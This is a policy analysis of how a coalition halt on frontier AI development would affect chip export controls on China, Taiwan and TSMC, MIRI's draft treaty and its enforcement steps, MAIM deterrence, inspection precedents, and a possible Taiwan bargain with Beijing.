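The halt helps most if Beijing was already afraid and the halt calms it. If Beijing was never very worried, the halt makes little difference. The worst of the four cases is the one where Beijing is afraid and doesn't believe the halt is real, because it still wants to deny America the chips but expects less American resistance.

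### Chip denial when only one side has stopped

During a halt, the coalition would withhold chips from China in the name of everyone's safety while keeping about nine times as many for itself. Chinese leaders would probably see this as containment, an attempt to hold back their economy and military. They already have reason to suspect that American export controls serve this purpose, and a coalition that had stopped racing to develop AI could no longer explain the controls as ordinary competition.

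The draft treaty would also deny non-members much more than the United States now denies China. Members would normally refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the equipment for making them, and would need permission to sell non-members any other chip made at 28 nanometres or below. Chinese designers can generally still order 28-nanometre chips from TSMC, so applying this rule strictly to China would affect far more than AI.

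Scher and colleagues suggest that members could go further and stop outsiders from renting members' chips or using members' AI models over the internet. In its essay on countries outside the agreement, MIRI also suggests restricting raw materials for the AI supply chain and banning imports of outsiders' AI services.

Cutting China off from ordinary chips as well as AI chips could make an attack on Taiwan more likely. AI chips account for little of what China would lose economically in a war, while the chips in its phones, cars and factory machines account for much more. If the coalition had already cut those off, China would have less to lose by attacking. The coalition would therefore have a strong reason to limit the ban to AI chips, high-bandwidth memory and advanced chipmaking equipment. A narrower ban would also be easier to defend as a safety measure.

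### What Washington and Taipei would still have at stake

In May, an article in The Wall Street Journal (2026) argued that a country determined to win the AI race could not let its chief rival control the industry the race depends on. The article called Taiwan the factory floor of American leadership in AI. This argument for protecting the island would be much weaker if the United States left the race.

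During a halt, American data centres would still need 5 to 6 million H100-equivalents a year to replace worn-out chips, about a tenth of what they could otherwise be expected to add in 2027. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China could cap production at roughly this level, with some room for approved new uses, and a coalition without China could set a similar limit.

The wider American economy would depend on Taiwan almost as much as before, since it also needs the island's chips for phones, computers and cars. Most of the American loss in Bloomberg's war scenario comes from industries that a halt would not affect, so the economic reason to defend Taiwan would largely remain. The political reason might weaken more, because American politicians have come to describe Taiwan's importance in terms of AI.

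Taiwan would have good reason to dislike a halt. It would lose some of its fastest-growing export business and perhaps some American protection. TSMC would have spare packaging capacity, and Chinese companies would be eager to use it. American law would forbid most of those orders, but the coalition would be asking Taiwanese officials to enforce restrictions on chips for China more strictly just when Taiwanese companies had more to gain from violating them.

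A halt could also drive skilled workers abroad. MIRI worries that AI researchers who lost their work would move to countries outside the halt, and proposes paying them to do safer research instead. Packaging engineers in Taiwan could leave too, and Chinese chipmakers already have strong reasons to recruit them. Compensating TSMC and its staff would be expensive, but it might do more to keep chips from China than another export rule.

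### A reason to destroy TSMC

Early in a halt, destroying TSMC would do little to keep the coalition from resuming AI development, because the coalition could restart at once with the chips it already had. TSMC's fabs would become more important if the halt lasted and those chips wore out.

If the coalition bought no new chips for five years, it would have 17 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2031, while China would have about 13 million if its production grew slowly and 46 million if it grew fast. The coalition might then need TSMC to regain its lead. If Chinese developers were close to superintelligence, Beijing might destroy TSMC's fabs to keep the coalition from rejoining the race.

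This danger is smaller if the coalition keeps replacing its chips, because it would then still have 38 million, or if the Arizona plants are ready to restart production. The coalition would be most exposed if it stopped making AI chips and postponed its American plants for lack of orders.

### Four ways to design a halt

Comparing designs requires some measure of how long containment would last, but nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence would take. Suppose that, with 2026 algorithms, it would take a hundred times as much as China's largest possible training run at the end of 2026. China could close that gap with a combination of more chips and better algorithms.

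With slow growth in production, China's chip stock would grow 3.2-fold in five years. If better algorithms also halved the compute needed each year, the same chips could do 32 times as much by then. Together these gains multiply to about 103, so containment would last about five years if the target were about 100 times beyond China's present reach. It would last three and a half years if algorithms improved threefold a year, and just over three if the chip stock also grew quickly. If the target were only ten times beyond China's present reach, containment would last two or three years across these cases.

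The six-month lead is MIRI's rough estimate for 2025, and everything else in the table is inferred from the compute model and the draft treaty. "Frozen production" means the coalition makes no AI chips but keeps making other advanced chips.

| Design | China's gain from attacking Taiwan | Coalition's loss | How long containment could last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's race with export controls | Stops most of the growth in American compute | About 55 million H100-equivalents of new chips in the first year | No containment; China stays perhaps six months behind |
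| Halt with production continuing and China denied | Slows the replacement of old chips and makes a later restart harder | 5 to 6 million replacements a year, minus what Arizona can supply | Three to five years |
| Halt with frozen production | Little at first; later, prevents the coalition from rebuilding its stock | Its main means of rebuilding, but no AI chips it was using | Three to five years, or five to nine if Chinese fabs stop too |
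| Halt that offers China monitored computing | Same as with denial, but China would lose the computing it was offered | Same as with denial | Two to four years if China's own chips stay unmonitored; as long as China complies if they don't |

Freezing chip production would hardly slow China down, even though it sounds stricter than denying China chips. SMIC and Huawei would carry on, since a coalition cannot freeze fabs in a country that hasn't joined. China would lose mainly the chips it now smuggles. Scher and colleagues treat a production ban as a fallback if inspectors can't track new chips or prevent smuggling, and they acknowledge that it would sacrifice useful applications.

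The range of five to nine years applies only if China also stops making chips and 15 per cent of its chips wear out each year. Stopping Chinese production would take sabotage, war or China's consent. Even then, better algorithms would eventually make up for the lost chips.

The offer of monitored computing gives China something to lose. Chinese companies could use chips in coalition data centres for medicine, industry or ordinary chatbots while inspectors checked that nobody trained a prohibited model. MIRI proposes offering monitored computing as an inducement to join, and the draft treaty would let outsiders rent monitored chips unless the members forbade it.

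Offering Chinese companies computing abroad could help China train AI at home, because computing is interchangeable. If the companies served their users from a million monitored H100-equivalents abroad, they could free up to a million of their own for training. In the compute model, China could spare 400,000 for its largest run. With another million, it would have 1.4 million and would reach the hundredfold target a year or more sooner. To prevent this, the coalition would have to make the offer conditional on inspections of China's own large data centres, and accepting those would bring China close to joining the halt.

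All the estimates of containment also assume that the coalition stays together. MIRI itself expects that countries with their own chips might leave the agreement and join the race if they doubted that anyone could stop an outsider. If China were the outsider, they would have good reason for that doubt from the start. A halt could therefore end well before China reached superintelligence, because its members could see China getting closer.

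### MIRI's steps of enforcement

The draft treaty lets members take "protective actions" against any country that appears to be developing superintelligence, whether or not it has signed. Except in an emergency, they would first try measures such as trade restrictions, limits on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. They could then sabotage the country's AI development through cyber operations, seize its chips, or use military force to disable its hardware. The draft calls protective actions a last resort. It requires a public statement of what would end each one and forbids using them to annex territory or overthrow a government.

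Read literally, the draft treaty would allow action against China on the first day. It presumes that any unauthorised training run above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, and a Chinese company with 10,000 H200s could exceed those limits in three days. No sensible government would start a war over such a run. The coalition would need a second, much higher threshold for using force, and the draft doesn't include one.

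Other parts of the procedure would fail against China too. China has a veto in the Security Council. The agreement's members promise not to treat one another's protective actions as aggression, but China would not have promised this. The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite include sanctions and air strikes on Iran, the Stuxnet computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons or could cut off most of the world's rare earths in response.

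The Chinese answers below are inferences from what China has done before and what it is able to do.

| Coalition's step | What it could do to China | Likely Chinese answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Restrict trade, investment and visas | Restrict exports of rare earths, gallium and germanium |
| Cyber disruption | Corrupt training runs or damage data centres | Cyberattacks on fabs and their power and water suppliers, perhaps with a quarantine of Taiwan |
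| Seizing chips | Stop smuggled shipments and cut off Chinese customers' rented chips | Inspect or seize chips leaving Taiwan |
| Disabling hardware | Attack data centres or fabs in China | Missile strikes on TSMC, a blockade, or a wider war |

China could respond to sanctions with a quarantine of Taiwan, or to a cyberattack by cutting off mineral exports, rather than answering each step in kind. But it would probably start with milder responses, which are cheaper and easier to withdraw.

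### Rare earths as an answer to sanctions

China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Since April 2025 it has required export licences for seven of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which go into powerful magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

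In October 2025 China added five more elements to its rare earth controls and claimed control over foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. That claim resembles the American rule that covers TSMC's chips. Beijing suspended the October measures after a summit between Xi and Trump, then extended the suspension until 10 January 2027, as The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports. China still requires licences for the first seven elements.

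China has also suspended its December 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs until 27 January 2027. Sales to the American military remain forbidden.

Beijing announced that extension on 24 November, five days after the United States stopped most of the remaining TSMC orders from Chinese designers. It evidently didn't think the tighter chip restrictions justified an immediate minerals ban while the two governments were negotiating over trade. But it extended the suspension by only two months, so it can soon make the threat again. A UBS analyst quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) said Beijing had warned of countermeasures if Washington restricted its access to AI chips in overseas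 data centres.

A Chinese ban on mineral exports in response to sanctions would also affect Taiwan, even without military action. Chipmaking machines contain rare earths, so a long cutoff could delay the American fabs that are meant to reduce dependence on the island. It could also slow production of the missiles the United States would need to defend Taiwan.

This leverage won't last forever, because other countries are trying to build their own supply. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think China's economic leverage may diminish and that Beijing could consider more drastic steps as its fears grow. But Freedom Bunker reports that China is expected to dominate the rare-earth supply chain until at least 2030. So in the first years of a halt, China could probably answer sanctions without acting against Taiwan. Taiwan would become a more likely target later, at about the time containment was also failing.

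### From cyberattacks to strikes

Cyber sabotage would be the easiest step for a coalition to take secretly. It might ruin a training run or damage equipment, but Chinese engineers could make repairs and start again. China could also respond secretly, since American agencies believe that Chinese hackers have already entered the networks of energy and water companies. Neither side would be sure how far the other would go.

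Seizing chips would have limited effect because the coalition couldn't seize those inside China without invading. It could disconnect the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad, and it could stop ships suspected of carrying smuggled servers. But if American officers stopped ships near China, Beijing could cite this as a precedent for having its own coast guard inspect cargo from Taiwan.

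Destroying China's AI hardware would require an enormous campaign. Huawei's data centre at Horinger holds only about 2 per cent of China's AI compute. If Chinese companies spread their 4 million H100-equivalents over sites holding 10,000 each, the coalition would have to find and hit 400 sites. Scher and colleagues think finding sites of that size is probably feasible, but they are unsure about sites holding 1,000. Spreading the chips over sites that small would raise the number of targets to 4,000.

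If the coalition destroyed AI infrastructure in China, China could retaliate against a much easier target. TSMC's fabs and packaging plants are close together and within range of Chinese missiles, and chip denial would already have taken away most of what China gets from them. Beijing could also present the strike as proportionate, since it would be hitting the same kind of target. This seems the most likely way for a halt to cause an attack on Taiwan.

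Data centres have already become military targets. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) calls this the first deliberate physical attack on privately owned data centres. The war had already begun, so the strikes provide little evidence about whether two nuclear powers would start a war by attacking data centres.

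The United States had its own debate about such attacks in the autumn of 2026. It followed the CNAS report on AGI, published on 27 August, which advises Washington to rehearse when and how it would act against a Chinese AGI project. The discussion soon turned to strikes on Chinese data centres, and critics warned that these could start a war between nuclear powers.

CNAS considered a scenario in which the United States was still competing in AI. It also doubts that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance, which weakens the case for strikes. People who fear extinction from AI have a stronger motive for strikes, because they think a superintelligence would be disastrous whoever built it. But a stronger motive would not make the strikes more effective or China less likely to retaliate.

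### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal for using such threats to keep the peace is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). It is named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that sees its rival approaching superintelligence would fear that the rival might lose control of the system, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Either would threaten the country's survival, so it would sabotage the rival's project first. If every government expects this, none will try to get superintelligence alone.

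The sabotage could range from secretly spoiling training runs to physically destroying AI infrastructure. The plan also includes keeping dangerous AI and chips away from terrorists and staying competitive with rival states. A companion post, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, says the result could be stable but that keeping it stable could require care.

If China did not join a halt, the coalition could threaten to sabotage Chinese training runs, but it would have none of its own for China to sabotage in return. China would have to threaten something else to protect its AI projects, and TSMC would be the obvious choice. A doctrine meant to protect both sides from superintelligence would then put Taiwan's fabs at risk.

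*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, 2025) appeared in the same year as the proposal and criticised it. Mazarr restates the main objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Both argue that the threat isn't credible, because neither country could destroy hundreds of AI targets in the other without nuclear weapons. They add that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. A country might also hope to reach superintelligence before anyone attacked it, and then be able to block the attack.

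The RAND researchers worry most that each government would watch the other's AI programme with near-paranoid intensity and might start a war over a misunderstanding. Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear deterrence worked because each side could survive a first strike and retaliate, so neither had to attack early, whereas MAIM would require both sides to be ready to attack first.

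A halt resolves one of these objections in theory, because the treaty defines a prohibited training run exactly. But 10^24 FLOP is far too low a threshold for starting a war, and a run that takes three days could finish before anybody noticed it. A higher threshold would be more believable, but the coalition would still have to find out what was happening in Chinese data centres. The objection about hundreds of targets still applies in full.

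### Preparing to live with a Chinese breakthrough

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also improve its intelligence gathering, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its data centres and society harder to damage. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps over a longer period, with no single moment when one country gains complete control. On this view, terrorist misuse and AI systems that escape control are more pressing dangers than a sudden Chinese victory.

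His plan is hard to combine with a halt. It would require the coalition to give up the right to take military action against Chinese AI, a right that Scher and colleagues consider essential to deterrence. It would also require the coalition to keep up with China, which it could not do once it had stopped training.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also published by RAND, proposes a related plan. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against new AI-enabled weapons, so that it could get through the transition to AGI safely whoever leads it. Frelinger and Mueller say this is a way neither to win the race nor to slow it down.

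For Taiwan, this kind of resilience would mean packaging plants in Arizona, spare chips in storage, and data centres that don't depend on a few sites. China would then gain less from attacking the island, whether or not there was a halt. These measures are worth taking even if the rest of the strategy isn't adopted, and they would be much less provocative than a plan to bomb data centres.

But the rideout strategy assumes that the United States could survive an AGI that somebody else built. Most supporters of a halt fear a system that nobody can control, and spare chips and well-protected data centres would help little against one. If they are right, a coalition that chose to ride out a Chinese breakthrough would have given up on the purpose of the halt.

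## Taiwan's place in a halt and Beijing's price for joining

Inspectors could monitor TSMC's fabs without anyone recognising Taiwan as a state, since nuclear inspectors have worked on the island on that basis since 1971. It is much less clear whether China would join a halt in return for American concessions over Taiwan. Beijing does not appear to have proposed such a trade, and control of the island would give it the best means of later breaking its promise to halt.

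### Why Taiwan cannot simply sign

Only about a dozen states have diplomatic relations with Taiwan, and none of them makes advanced chips. In 1971 the United Nations General Assembly gave China's seat to the People's Republic. The resolution doesn't mention Taiwan, but Beijing says it settled the island's status, and objects whenever Taiwan tries to join a treaty as a state. Taiwan has belonged to APEC, the forum of Pacific economies, since 1991, but Fair Observer's *Taiwan’s Fate* recounts that no Taiwanese president has attended its summit. In November 2026 President Lai sent Stan Shih, a founder of the computer maker Acer.

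Under MIRI's draft treaty, members may normally sell chipmaking equipment only to other members. If Taiwan could not join, the treaty, read literally, would stop ASML from selling lithography machines to TSMC. Negotiators would need to give Taiwan an exception or a special form of membership.

If China stayed out of the coalition, it would have no vote on who takes part, so the members could let Taiwan sign. But Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands would probably prefer a less provocative arrangement. China would also find it harder to join later if the treaty treated Taiwan as a state.

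### Three precedents and a fishing treaty

The government in Taipei ratified the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, while it still held China's seat at the United Nations. On 6 December 1971 it signed an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Three days later the IAEA's board recognised the People's Republic as China's only representative, and Taipei lost its membership, but the inspections continued. The IAEA calls its relations with the island non-governmental and lists it as "Taiwan, China". Beijing joined the agency in 1984 and has tolerated the arrangement since.

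The United States kept its part after it broke off official relations with Taiwan in 1979. American law lets Washington deal with Taiwan through two nominally unofficial bodies, the American Institute in Taiwan and Taipei's representative office in Washington. The two bodies signed the current nuclear cooperation agreement, under which Taiwan has given up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel.

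Inspections alone did not end Taiwan's secret work on nuclear weapons. A senior nuclear scientist defected to the United States around the start of 1988, and Washington then made Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor. It could do this because Taiwan depended on American fuel and protection. In a halt, Washington could similarly threaten to withhold chipmaking tools and software, but it would have less influence if it had already bargained away its protection of Taiwan.

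Taiwan was able to join the World Trade Organization (WTO) because the WTO admits any "separate customs territory" that runs its own trade policy, even if it isn't a state. Taiwan applied to the WTO's predecessor in 1990 and became a member on 1 January 2002. It joined three weeks after China because the existing members had agreed that China should enter first. Taiwan has a vote and can bring complaints against other members, including China. But the WTO has no factory inspectors, and its disputes take years to resolve.

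Taiwan does not belong to the main international export-control agreements, but it follows them by copying their lists of sensitive goods into its own law. This needs nobody's consent, so it is the quickest option. It also gives foreign inspectors no right of entry, and Taiwan has no vote on the lists.

A recent example of such alignment is the Pax Silica Declaration, an American-led statement on AI supply chains. By April 2026 it had 14 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, according to the Stimson Center. Taiwan has not signed, but it endorsed the principles in a joint statement with the United States in January, and American officials have hinted that it may sign later. Nearly every country needed for chip denial is already in this group, but the declaration only sets out principles and does not create an inspection system.

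The fisheries treaty for the western and central Pacific may be the most useful model for including Taiwan in a halt. China is a member, and Taiwan takes part as a "fishing entity", a category that lets it accept the rules in writing and join in decisions without signing as a state.

| Precedent | Inspections | Taiwan's vote | Best use in a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | On the island | No | Monitoring fabs and packaging plants |
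| World Trade Organization | None | Yes | A seat for Taiwan as a customs territory |
| Pacific fisheries | Of ships at sea | Yes | A seat for Taiwan as a "chip-producing entity" |
| Export-control alignment | None by foreigners | No | Refusing Chinese orders before a treaty is ready |

The nuclear arrangement is the best model for monitoring fabs, because it has given foreign inspectors access to sensitive Taiwanese sites for over half a century. Its main fault is that Taiwan has no say in the rules. A halt could correct this by combining a three-way inspection agreement with a seat for Taiwan modelled on the fisheries treaty.

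### What inspectors would count

Nuclear inspectors compare a plant's records with what they find there. Chip inspectors could do the same with processors:

Closing stock = opening stock + processors made − processors scrapped − processors shipped

AI processors are easy to tell from phone chips by their size, their circuits for multiplying matrices and, once packaged, the high-bandwidth memory around them. Scrap would be the hardest part to check, because a fab could record working processors as rejects. If a fab processing 20,000 wafers a month left two working processors per wafer out of its reports, it could hide 40,000 a month, or 480,000 a year. That is nearly half of what all Chinese fabs might make in 2027.

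Inspectors could prevent this by testing samples of the rejects and watching the fab destroy them. They could also count memory stacks. An H100 uses five, so finishing 40,000 stolen processors would take 200,000, most of them from South Korea, where other inspectors would be counting. But this check would miss bare processors smuggled to China and packaged there with Chinese memory, so inspectors would still have to monitor the rejects.

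TSMC would worry about its trade secrets, since some inspectors would come from countries with competing chipmakers. The inspectors would need to see wafer counts, outlines of chip designs and shipping records, but not the process recipes that give TSMC its high yields. Inspections under a halt could start at the packaging plants, which handle fewer of those secrets.

### What Taiwan wants

Taiwan's government does not appear to have taken a position on a halt, but its interests are fairly clear. TSMC told investors that AI accelerators brought in nearly a fifth of its revenue in 2025. If a halt cut those orders by nine tenths, leaving mainly replacements for worn-out chips, TSMC would lose about a sixth of its revenue based on its 2025 sales mix, and more based on today's. According to the Stimson Center, the government also announced a domestic AI programme of ten initiatives in January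 2026, partly to make up for a low birth rate and a shortage of workers. Existing models could do some of that work during a halt.

Taipei also wants the world to need its chips. Goldstein says Taiwanese officials have been telling the American foreign policy elite that "Taiwan is indispensable" to the US economy and national security. Their resistance to moving too much of the industry to the United States is consistent with that message. Some critics say the United States is "hollowing out" Taiwan's chip industry. Fan (2026) reports in *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* that Chris Miller, a historian of the industry, told a forum in Taipei that this accusation is a flawed political weapon because the industry is doing better than ever.

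Taiwan's government has been more willing to restrict exports than its lack of criminal penalties for AI chip sales suggests. In June 2025 it put Huawei and SMIC on its list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese companies need permission to supply them. That September it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the status of its office there, then suspended the limits within days. Taiwan can evidently restrict chips for its own purposes, and it might do so more readily under rules it helped write than under orders from Washington.

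### What Trump and Xi have said

President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington on 24 September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. They discussed both Taiwan and AI, but no public account shows either leader offering a concession on one in return for a concession on the other.

In May, Xi said that mishandling Taiwan would put relations "in great jeopardy", according to *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026). The two governments also agreed that AI safety measures were important. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the official AI talks planned for September as a follow-up.

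Before the Washington summit, Beijing reportedly threatened to cancel the visit if Trump approved the frozen $14 billion arms package for Taiwan. The package includes air defence missiles and would be the largest American arms sale to the island. Sources expected Xi to ask for an end to arms sales under a 1982 joint statement, according to The News International's *Trump-Xi meeting could put Taiwan arms sales in focus* (2026). *White House jokes that Trump could sell weapons to China and Taiwan* (Finley, 2026) reports that the American ambassador to China, David Perdue, later said Trump had described the sales as routine and had asked whether China would like to buy American weapons too.

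At the same summit, Xi urged the United States to oppose Taiwanese independence and said the two countries should keep AI under human control. DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reports that Trump wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and had dismissed warnings of catastrophe as a "hoax". The governments set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They did not negotiate over advanced chips, which the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called "the crown jewels of American technology", as quoted in ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*.

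On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such discussions could one day help inspectors, but they are not a step towards a halt.

The main account of the Shenzhen meeting is Chinese. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi repeated his call for human control of AI and told the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan. It says Trump replied that his country "does not support" Taiwanese independence. That is the usual American wording, and Beijing would prefer "opposes". Fakti.bg's *China*, a Bulgarian report published after the meeting, says the White House had not released a transcript to confirm the remark.

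The presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Wu Xinbo of Fudan University said that American handling of Taiwan directly affects this stability. One plan could therefore cover both Taiwan and AI, though that is speculation. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to The Standard's *Pyongyang’s Beijing pivot* (2026).

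### What Beijing might ask for

Beijing's known demands are much smaller than control of Taiwan. The table separates them from concessions that it might seek in a larger bargain.

| American concession | Beijing's known position | Could Washington withdraw it? | Effect on TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying that it "opposes" independence | Xi asked for this in September | Yes, with a new statement | Almost none |
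| Ending or limiting arms sales | Long-standing demand | Yes, but replacing missed deliveries would take years | A blockade becomes easier |
| Promising not to fight for Taiwan | Opposes American interference, but has not publicly tied this promise to AI | Only slowly once American forces have moved | China can coerce the company more easily |
| Accepting Chinese rule | Unification is its declared goal, but not a known condition for an AI deal | No | China controls the fabs |

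China might also join without receiving concessions. If its leaders came to fear losing control of AI, a halt would serve their interests, and Xi's repeated remarks about human control suggest that they take the problem at least somewhat seriously. But he has not called for a halt, and neither government has supported proposals to slow down.

### The case for a bargain

The best argument for linking Taiwan to a halt is that containment without China might last only three to five years, while a halt may need to last decades. Beijing cares more about Taiwan than about almost anything else Washington could offer. People who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone could reasonably conclude that even a very large concession is worthwhile, since Taiwan's people would die too if the halt failed.

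Some American analysts want to give up the commitment to Taiwan whether or not there is a halt. A policy brief from the Brookings Institution, in a series on options for Taiwan policy, argues that the island is not a vital American interest and that the United States should say it won't fight for it. According to the brief, a war would kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people on each side, and even the loss of Taiwan's chips would be manageable. It cites industry estimates that the United States could make about 30 per cent of the most advanced chips by 2032. If Washington was going to adopt this policy in any case, it would make sense to get Beijing to join a halt in return.

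In 2015 the political scientist Charles Glaser proposed a trade in which the United States would end its commitment to defend Taiwan if China settled its maritime disputes peacefully and accepted the American military presence in East Asia. China's participation in an AI halt would be far more valuable to the United States than those concessions, but also much harder to verify.

According to the brief, China's need for TSMC probably deters an attack. That part of its argument is weaker now, because TSMC has refused most advanced Chinese orders since 19 November. If Taiwan also lost American protection, it would have lost both of the things that were supposed to keep it safe.

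### The case against

Taiwan does not belong to the United States, so Washington could offer Beijing only an end to its support for the island. The Taiwanese might still resist unification. Beijing would then have to use force to get what it thought it had been promised, and the bargain could cause the war it was meant to prevent.

Negotiating over Taiwan's future could also break up the coalition. Taiwanese officials would have little reason to admit inspectors or refuse Chinese orders while the United States, their main protector, was holding those talks. Japan and South Korea also rely on American promises, and denying China chips requires cooperation from both.

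Congress would be another obstacle. Democrats, who won control of it in November, criticised the September summit and called for the release of Taiwan's security assistance. Observers quoted in The Star's *US hawks push Trump on multibillion-dollar Taiwan arms deal* (2026) thought Trump might be "miscalculating" if he used the arms package to put pressure on Beijing.

### Whether either side could take back its part

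In the 1982 statement, the United States said it intended to reduce arms sales to Taiwan gradually. President Reagan wrote privately that this depended on China seeking a peaceful solution, and the sales never ended. Chinese leaders have good reason to think a future president could go back on a concession made only in words, so they would probably want something harder to undo.

Moving American forces away would be harder to undo. The Brookings Institution brief says that such moves would show everyone that American policy had changed and would make Taiwan more difficult to defend. The brief presents this as a reason to act quickly, but it is a serious drawback in a bargain over AI, because China could restart a prohibited training run in days, while the United States might need years to rebuild its position.

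China would keep its promise as long as:

Benefits still to come + cost of being punished ≥ gain from breaking the promise

Suppose Beijing would gain 40 by breaking the promise, but would lose 20 through punishment and 30 in American concessions still to come. Beijing would comply, because it would lose 50 to gain 40. Once Washington had made every concession, Beijing would lose only 20 and would do better to break the promise. These numbers are made up, but the problem applies to any concession that Washington makes early and can't take back.

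Making concessions to Beijing in stages would help. For instance, Washington could delay some arms deliveries to Taiwan for a year at a time, and renew the delay only if Chinese data centres passed inspection. Taiwan would bear the risk, since it would have fewer weapons if the deal failed. Beijing might also refuse such a temporary concession.

### Whether inspectors could check China's promise

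If China joined, inspectors could enter its data centres and fabs, which would be much better than relying on satellite pictures. But they would first have to find the chips, and estimates of China's stock differ by 1.8 million H100-equivalents, far more than any secret project would need. Chinese companies also have reason to hide smuggled chips, so an amnesty for declaring them might help more than many surprise inspections.

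Suppose inspectors accounted for 99 per cent of a stock of 4 million chips. The missing 40,000 could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about ten weeks, but they would be hard to hide in one place. Splitting them into 40 groups of 1,000 would make them harder to find, but each group would need about a month to reach 10^24 FLOP, and combining the groups for one large run would be difficult. Inspectors could therefore probably catch a large, quick breach, though perhaps not a slow one that relied on better algorithms.

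### A breach with TSMC in Chinese hands

If China controlled TSMC, a Chinese breach of the halt would be far more dangerous. At the 2026 rate, the world receives about 2.6 million H100-equivalents of AI chips a month, nearly all with processors from TSMC. That monthly total is more than twice what Chinese fabs might make in all of 2027. If China took over TSMC peacefully and production was still at that level, two months of output would more than double China's stock of AI chips.

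A halt would probably have reduced production by then. Replacing the coalition's worn-out chips takes about half a million new chips a month, so two months of output would add roughly a million. To make more, China would need memory from South Korea, which the coalition would stop sending after a breach. Inspectors could limit the danger with little effort by keeping stocks of high-bandwidth memory in Taiwan small. The coalition could also withdraw parts and service for the machines, though production might continue for some time with supplies already there.

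Over several years, what TSMC's engineers know might matter more than the chips. China could use that knowledge to improve SMIC's processes, while the coalition would find it harder to rebuild its own stock of chips.

A bargain limited to wording and temporary delays in arms deliveries would avoid most of these dangers, and Washington could end it if inspections failed. But it might be too little to persuade China to join. Accepting Chinese rule over Taiwan might be enough, but the coalition would then depend on China's good faith more than it does now.
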